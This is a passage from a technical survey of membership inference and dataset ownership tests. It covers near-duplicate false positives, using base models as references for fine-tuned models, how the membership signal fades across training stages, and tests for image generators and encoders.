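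Newer measurements on text are much worse. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 200 news articles that had near copies elsewhere, such as other papers' versions of the same agency story. They fine-tuned 128 copies of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, deciding at random whether to include each article itself in the training data. They set LiRA's threshold to give an FPR of 1% on models trained on neither the article nor its near copies. When a model had trained on the near copies but not the article, LiRA flagged the article 99.7% of the time. At a nominal FPR of 5%, the simpler scores Min-K% and Min-K%++ flagged such articles 97% and 82% of the time. Articles without near copies did not have this problem.

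The usual FPR therefore describes only one kind of innocent developer. If a share π of the non-members under test have near copies in the training data, the real rate is:

- FPR = (1 − π) × FPR without near copies + π × FPR with near copies

When π is only 10%, a nominal 1% becomes 10.9%. These models were fine-tuned briefly on the news articles, which makes members easy to detect. In a model trained from scratch on trillions of tokens, both the article and its near copies would move the score less.

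Removing duplicates did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues measured similarity as the number of five-token sequences that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. They removed texts with a similarity of 0.80 or more and retrained, but the remaining near copies still caused false positives 92% to 99% of the time at a nominal rate of 5%. The threshold lets through fairly light edits, since changing four well-separated words in a 100-token passage lowers the similarity to 0.66. Full rewordings caused false positives only 10% of the time, twice the nominal rate.

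An auditor could raise the threshold until near copies no longer crossed it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, this cut the FPR of a plain loss test from 88% to 5%, but the TPR also fell, from 34% to zero for articles without near copies and from 99% to 17% for articles with them. The auditor could also train reference models on the near copies, but would have to find them first. When the training data contained eight near copies of a text, the FPR was 70% if the auditor found one of them, 19% if they found two, and 6% if they found four.

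When a model has trained on near copies of a record, whether an auditor can detect the exact record depends on the model's task. An image classifier that has trained on several altered copies of a picture learns almost nothing more from the original. With eight such copies in the training data, an auditor who had allowed for them flagged 11% of both members and non-members. Language models also retain information about the exact word sequence. The AUC for detecting an article itself, given its near copies, was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for detecting the near copies. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors claim only that the developer trained on the record or something close to it, unless they can rule out near copies.

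Randomly drawn marks avoid this source of false accusations only if the owner publishes whichever version is drawn. Nik Khah replaced one word in each of 92 sentences with a near-synonym, and the models gave the original a lower loss in more than 90% of the pairs. The gap was about the same for sentences that appeared once in the training data as for those that appeared a hundred times, so it reflected the author's choice of words and not memorization. If a novelist always published the original sentences and kept the edited ones hidden, the published sentences would probably have the lower loss in most pairs, even under a model that was never trained on the book.

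## Models that have been fine-tuned

Many companies that sell a language model did not train it from scratch. They took a finished model, the base model, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. An owner who suspects such a model may be asking either of two questions:

- Did the company use the data in the fine-tuning?
- Did the original developer use the data to train the base model, before anyone fine-tuned it?

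When a fine-tuned model has been trained on a given dataset, who is responsible can depend on whether the data was used to train the base model or to fine-tune it. Suppose that a start-up fine-tunes Meta's Llama on medical records and sells the result as a health chatbot. A hospital whose records are in the start-up's dataset has a complaint against the start-up, while a novelist whose books are in Llama's training data has one against Meta. The chatbot's weights may carry traces of both datasets, so a test on the chatbot alone can't always show which one contained the data.

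### The base model as a reference

For the fine-tuning question, the base model is a natural reference model, because it has the same history as the fine-tuned model up to the point where the company took over. The reference ratio then becomes the change in score that the fine-tuning caused. Here are three texts with invented losses:

| Text | Loss under the base model | Loss after fine-tuning | Change in score |
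|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answer used in the fine-tuning | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Similar medical answer left out | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Novel in the base model's training data | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

The subtraction removes most of the effects of the text's difficulty and the original training, since both models share them. It doesn't remove what the fine-tuned model learned about medical answers in general, which is the 0.3 in the second row, so the owner still needs similar records that the company did not use.

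The owner also has to know which base model the company started from, and companies often keep that secret. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight base version of OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, on up to a million question-and-answer examples, and compared its perplexity on each example with that of several other models. The average AUCs over four kinds of task were:

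| Reference model | 100,000 examples | 200,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| The true base model | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

An unrelated model did as well as the true base model or slightly better, so most of the benefit seems to come from correcting for how hard each text is to predict. But only the true base model helps to distinguish text used in fine-tuning from text used to train the base model. If OLMo's developer had trained the base model on a text and Llama's developer had not, comparing the fine-tuned OLMo with Llama could show a gap even if the text was not in the fine-tuning data.

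### Synthetic textbooks and medical answers

Niu and colleagues' method combines several scores and calibrates them on known non-members. They tested it on two fine-tuned models, using the base model as a reference. One was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 documents from Cosmopedia, a collection of educational texts written by a language model, with ten passes over the first 512 tokens of each document. The other was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 89,732 records from HealthCareMagic, a set of patients' questions with answers, and tested after two passes. For these records, they computed the scores on the answers only, with the question as context.

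Niu and colleagues compared their combination with the plain change in loss, the ratio of the two losses, and two scores that measure how the model's probability for a text changes when the prompt contains a hint. The hint is either a partly masked copy of the text or a similar text from elsewhere. The results for single records were:

| Score | Cosmopedia, AUC | Cosmopedia, TPR at 1% FPR | HealthCareMagic, AUC | HealthCareMagic, TPR at 1% FPR |
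|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loss | 0.757 | 9.9% | 0.761 | 1.5% |
| Ratio of losses | 0.807 | 10.8% | 0.781 | 1.5% |
| Hint from similar texts | 0.623 | 2.7% | 0.833 | 10.1% |
| Hint from masked copies | 0.610 | 2.6% | 0.935 | 29.3% |
| Combination | 0.848 | 15.2% | 0.970 | 53.5% |

No single score was best on both datasets. On the medical records, the change in loss had a respectable AUC but was barely better than guessing at a 1% FPR. A likely reason is that scores for short texts fluctuate more, so many of the most extreme scores may belong to short answers, whether or not the model trained on them.

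Niu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data are easier to detect than pre-training data because the model is trained on them repeatedly. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since the medical records were much easier to detect after two passes than the Cosmopedia documents were after ten. The two experiments also used different models and different kinds of text.

The researchers tested whole collections with the same tests, collection sizes and error limits as for the arXiv papers. When half the records were members, the test detected 96.7% to 100% of the Cosmopedia collections and all the medical ones. At that share, the lists of individual records included about 75% of the medical records used in training, rising to over 90% at higher shares. The lists always included less than a third of the Cosmopedia records used in training. The measured FDR stayed below its 10% target on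 both datasets when the calibration records were well matched.

When only a tenth of the Cosmopedia records were members, the energy test detected between 9.1% and 26.2% of the collections. The strength of a negative result as evidence therefore depends heavily on how much of the collection the company would have used. For an auditor who starts with a 50% probability of use, a negative result should lower it to about 3% if the company would have used half the records. If the company would have used a tenth, the probability falls only to about 44%, even with the highest detection rate.

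### Calibration records of the wrong length

Niu and colleagues also varied the calibration records for the medical data while leaving every score unchanged. For collections of 30 records, using 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 calibration records made little difference. Using a larger proportion of long answers raised the share of members found, but it also pushed the FDR above its target in collections with few members.

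When the calibration records score too low, every disputed record looks more unusual than it is, so both figures rise. For example, if long unused answers rarely get extreme scores, a calibration set full of them makes short unused answers look suspicious. The problem appears first in collections with few members, where the procedure has the least room for error. Even with good calibration, the procedure's false discovery rate can reach 9% when a tenth of the records are members, compared with 5% when half are. An auditor of question-and-answer data should therefore match the calibration records to the disputed ones by length before looking at any scores.

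A membership inference test can give a false positive when the suspected data and the comparison data cover different subjects. Zhang, Liu and Wei fine-tuned the OLMo 3 base model on 10,000 examples, then used perplexity to compare mathematics problems with general questions, none of which were in the training data. Perplexity separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.949, which would have wrongly suggested that the model had been trained on one of them.

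### Fine-tuning on millions of examples

The audits of Niu and colleagues resemble a small firm adapting a model to one subject. Large developers fine-tune on far more data, usually in three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains to predict the words of a model answer to each question.
2. In preference training, the model sees two answers to the same question, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other.
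3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the answers that earn a high reward more likely.

Zhang, Liu and Wei fine-tuned OLMo 3 in sequence on 2.15 million question-and-answer pairs, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 questions for reinforcement learning. Before each stage, they set aside 250 random examples of each of four kinds as non-members. Classifiers given only the text could hardly separate members from non-members, with average AUCs of 0.52 to 0.53.

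Without a reference model, Min-K%++ was the best score for the supervised stage, with AUCs from 0.60 for mathematics to 0.76 for general questions. Adding the base model as a reference raised the AUCs of plain Min-K% from 0.54–0.66 to 0.77–0.85. Scale weakens the membership signal, but a good reference model recovers much of it, as in the OLMo 2 experiment.

For preference training and reinforcement learning, none of the thirteen scores had an AUC above 0.55 on any kind of task. Reference models didn't help much, and neither did a method designed for preference data, which caught at most 6.3% of members on average at a 5% FPR. The training objective probably explains this. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact words in the dataset, while preference training only needs a gap between two answers. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it wrote itself, so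 a dataset of questions contributes no answer text. If a company used someone's questions for reinforcement learning, none of these scores is likely to detect it.

The same applies to text that a company uses only as context. During supervised fine-tuning, the software usually computes the loss on the answer and skips the prompt. If a developer put a newspaper's articles in the prompts and trained the model on summaries of them, the training would not directly raise the probability of the articles' own words. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found this effect with planted secrets in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. Models could reproduce a secret that was in their input but failed to recall it once the researchers removed it, even after extensive repetition in training. Recall could become reliable when the training required the model to predict the secret from the surrounding text.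 Memorisation also depended on when a secret appeared and which other secrets accompanied it. A failed test on one planted string is therefore weak evidence about records that the company may have formatted differently.

A dataset owner can instead mark the text before anyone trains a model on it. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang's test for a word-pair mark reliably gave p-values below 0.01 on fine-tuned models. The test uses only text that the model generates, so the owner doesn't need token probabilities or the base model.

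### Data from before the fine-tuning

If a dataset's owner wants to know whether it was used in the original training, the base model is the one to test, rather than the reference. An owner who finds a fine-tuned version of Llama should query Llama itself, since Meta has published its weights. The fine-tuned version is worth testing only when nobody outside the company can query the base model, as with most commercial chatbots.

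Later training can erase the trace of earlier data, because it adjusts the weights to fit new records and nothing in the new data keeps the loss on old records low. It can also obscure the trace with other changes to the scores. In the OLMo 2 experiment, swapping a tiny part of the other training data moved the scores of unseen documents about as much as training on a document moved its own score, and the amount varied by document. An outsider who can't repeat the company's fine-tuning on a reference model can't subtract these changes.

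Measurements of how much survives range from almost everything to almost nothing. Zhang, Liu and Wei fine-tuned a model on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, then put it through preference training and reinforcement learning on 10,000 examples each. They tested the same pairs after every stage with Min-K%++:

| Model tested | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.857 | 59.8% |
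| After preference training as well | 0.849 | 58.5% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.844 | 58.0% |

The later stages here were short, and the trace was strong to begin with. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied much longer later training. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, some up to 256 times. In some models, they inserted these texts during only one quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them. Copies saved during training showed that a model could forget such texts once they stopped appearing in its training data. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the final model memorised more than a model trained on them throughout.

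Fine-tuning usually involves much less text than the 75 billion tokens that followed the first quarter in that experiment, so it should erase less. But a newspaper article that the model read early in its original training may already have faded before fine-tuning began. "Not memorised" also refers to fairly simple measurements, which Wei, Godbole and colleagues describe as lower bounds, and the result could depend on which one they used. For recent Wikipedia passages inserted four times, the loss of a model with 8 billion weights showed significant memorisation, but a test of whether the model could reproduce the passage did not.

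Shi and colleagues ran their attacks on the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2. The best score for detecting pre-training data had an AUC of 0.61, averaged over four model sizes. They did not run the same comparison on the base models, so the figure doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from fine-tuning. The GSM8K mathematics problems, which the developers used in the middle stage of training, were still very easy to detect after fine-tuning. On these problems, five simple scores averaged an AUC of 0.97 for the largest OLMo 2 model and 0.99 for the largest OLMo 3 model. However, OLMo 2's final training stage also included material based on GSM8K, which may have made the problems easier to detect.

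These experiments only approximate the case that worries most owners, in which a developer trains a very large model once on trillions of tokens and then fine-tunes it at length. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their own marks. A negative result on a fine-tuned chatbot is therefore very weak evidence that the developer left the data out. If the owner drew the marks at random, later training lowers the power of the test but can't raise its false positive rate, because the draw doesn't affect the later data.

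### Altered copies of an image generator

Jiang and colleagues tested directly whether signs of membership survive fine-tuning in diffusion models, although their aim was to recognise a stolen model. The owner keeps some of the training images private and, if a suspect model shows traces of them, concludes that it was derived from their own. The score is the reconstruction error described earlier, and a small network again sets the threshold for each image.

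Jiang and colleagues fit these thresholds with quantile regression and average them over 50 networks, each trained on a different random sample, to reduce noise. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an FPR of 1 in 1,000 requires an error at least 3.09 standard deviations below the network's prediction, and an FPR of 1 in 10,000 requires 3.72. With the stricter threshold, the method flagged 62.9% of the training images of a model trained on CIFAR-10. It also flagged 79% to 84% of 1,000 photographs that the researchers had used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. A photographer whose pictures a company used for fine-tuning would have a much easier case than one whose pictures were among the billions in the original training set.

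The number of flagged images then goes into a binomial test. With 5,000 private images and an FPR of 1 in 1,000, membership inference would flag five on average if the model had not been trained on them. The test requires a p-value below one in a million, which takes 20 flagged images. For the CIFAR-10 model, membership inference flags about three-quarters of the training images at this FPR, or nearly 3,800 out of 5,000.

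That margin is very large, but the one-in-a-million guarantee depends on the bell curve being accurate more than three standard deviations from its centre. If the true rate were 5 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, an innocent model would flag 25 images on average and fail the test about 87% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also require the owner's model to reconstruct the private images much better than public models do, but this condition doesn't test the suspect model, so it gives an innocent suspect little protection.

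To imitate a thief, the researchers altered the CIFAR-10 model and tested it again with the same thresholds:

| Alteration | AUC | TPR at 1 in 1,000 | TPR at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 75.3% | 62.9% |
| Fine-tuning to change the overall look of its images | 0.982 | 75.5% | 62.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the same length | 0.981 | 75.4% | 62.3% |
| Slight random noise in the weights | 0.981 | 74.4% | 61.4% |
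| Ten times as much noise | 0.976 | 79.6% | 68.4% |

The trace was still detectable after all four alterations. The fine-tuning lasted only 500 steps, so the results don't show whether the trace would remain if a thief retrained the model for much longer. In the last row, more noise made members and non-members harder to tell apart, yet the method flagged more members. The fixed thresholds were probably flagging more non-members as well, in which case the stated false positive rate no longer held for the altered model.

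A thief can evade the test entirely by generating 50,000 images with the stolen model and training a new model on them. The test's AUC on the new model was 0.492, and it flagged none of the private images. This negative result is correct in the narrow sense that the new model never trained on the private images themselves, but the test failed to detect the theft.

### Image encoders put to other uses

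A company can also take an encoder, which turns images into lists of numbers, and fine-tune it into something quite different, such as a classifier of food photographs. The dataset that an owner wants to trace may have been used only to train the encoder. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models*, designed a test for encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of images:

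1. The owner trains a small network, the decoder, on 20,000 images from the dataset. It learns to fill in what is missing from the encoder's output when part of an image is hidden.
2. The owner measures the decoder's error on other images from the dataset and on private images that the encoder can't have seen.
3. The owner repeats the measurement on 30 random samples of 1,024 images from each group, and runs a paired t-test of whether the private images have the larger errors.

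Neither group was used to train the decoder, so a difference between them should come from the encoder. On 14 public encoders trained on ImageNet, the p-values ranged from about 10⁻⁶ to 0.03. The researchers then fine-tuned four of the encoders to classify photographs of food or places, and ran the test on the class scores alone. The test still detected the ImageNet training after this change of task, with all eight p-values at 0.01 or lower.

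Xie and colleagues tested the same 14 encoders for three datasets that none of them had been trained on, and the results are less reassuring than they look. None of the 42 p-values was below 0.72, and 40 were 0.92 or higher. A valid test would spread them evenly between 0 and 1. Values so close to 1 mean that the private images were consistently easier to reconstruct than the dataset's images, for reasons unrelated to the encoder's training. Here the difference made a false accusation less likely. With another dataset the difference could be reversed, and drawing 30 samples from the same pool of images would make it look highly significant.

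Backdoor marks do worse on encoders because almost any encoder gives similar outputs for images that share a pattern. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) adapted one such mark to encoders trained to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. The owner adds a fixed pattern to some images and later checks whether the encoder's outputs for images with the pattern are unusually similar. In the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, the p-value was about 10⁻³¹⁷ for an encoder trained on the marked dataset, but it was also low, between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴⁹, for encoders trained on three other datasets. Xie and colleagues got the same result with masked encoders, where the mark led to an accusation every time.

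The decoder test can give a false negative if the owner has too few images available. With 256 images per sample instead of 1,024, the test missed two of three encoders that had trained on ImageNet, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.09.
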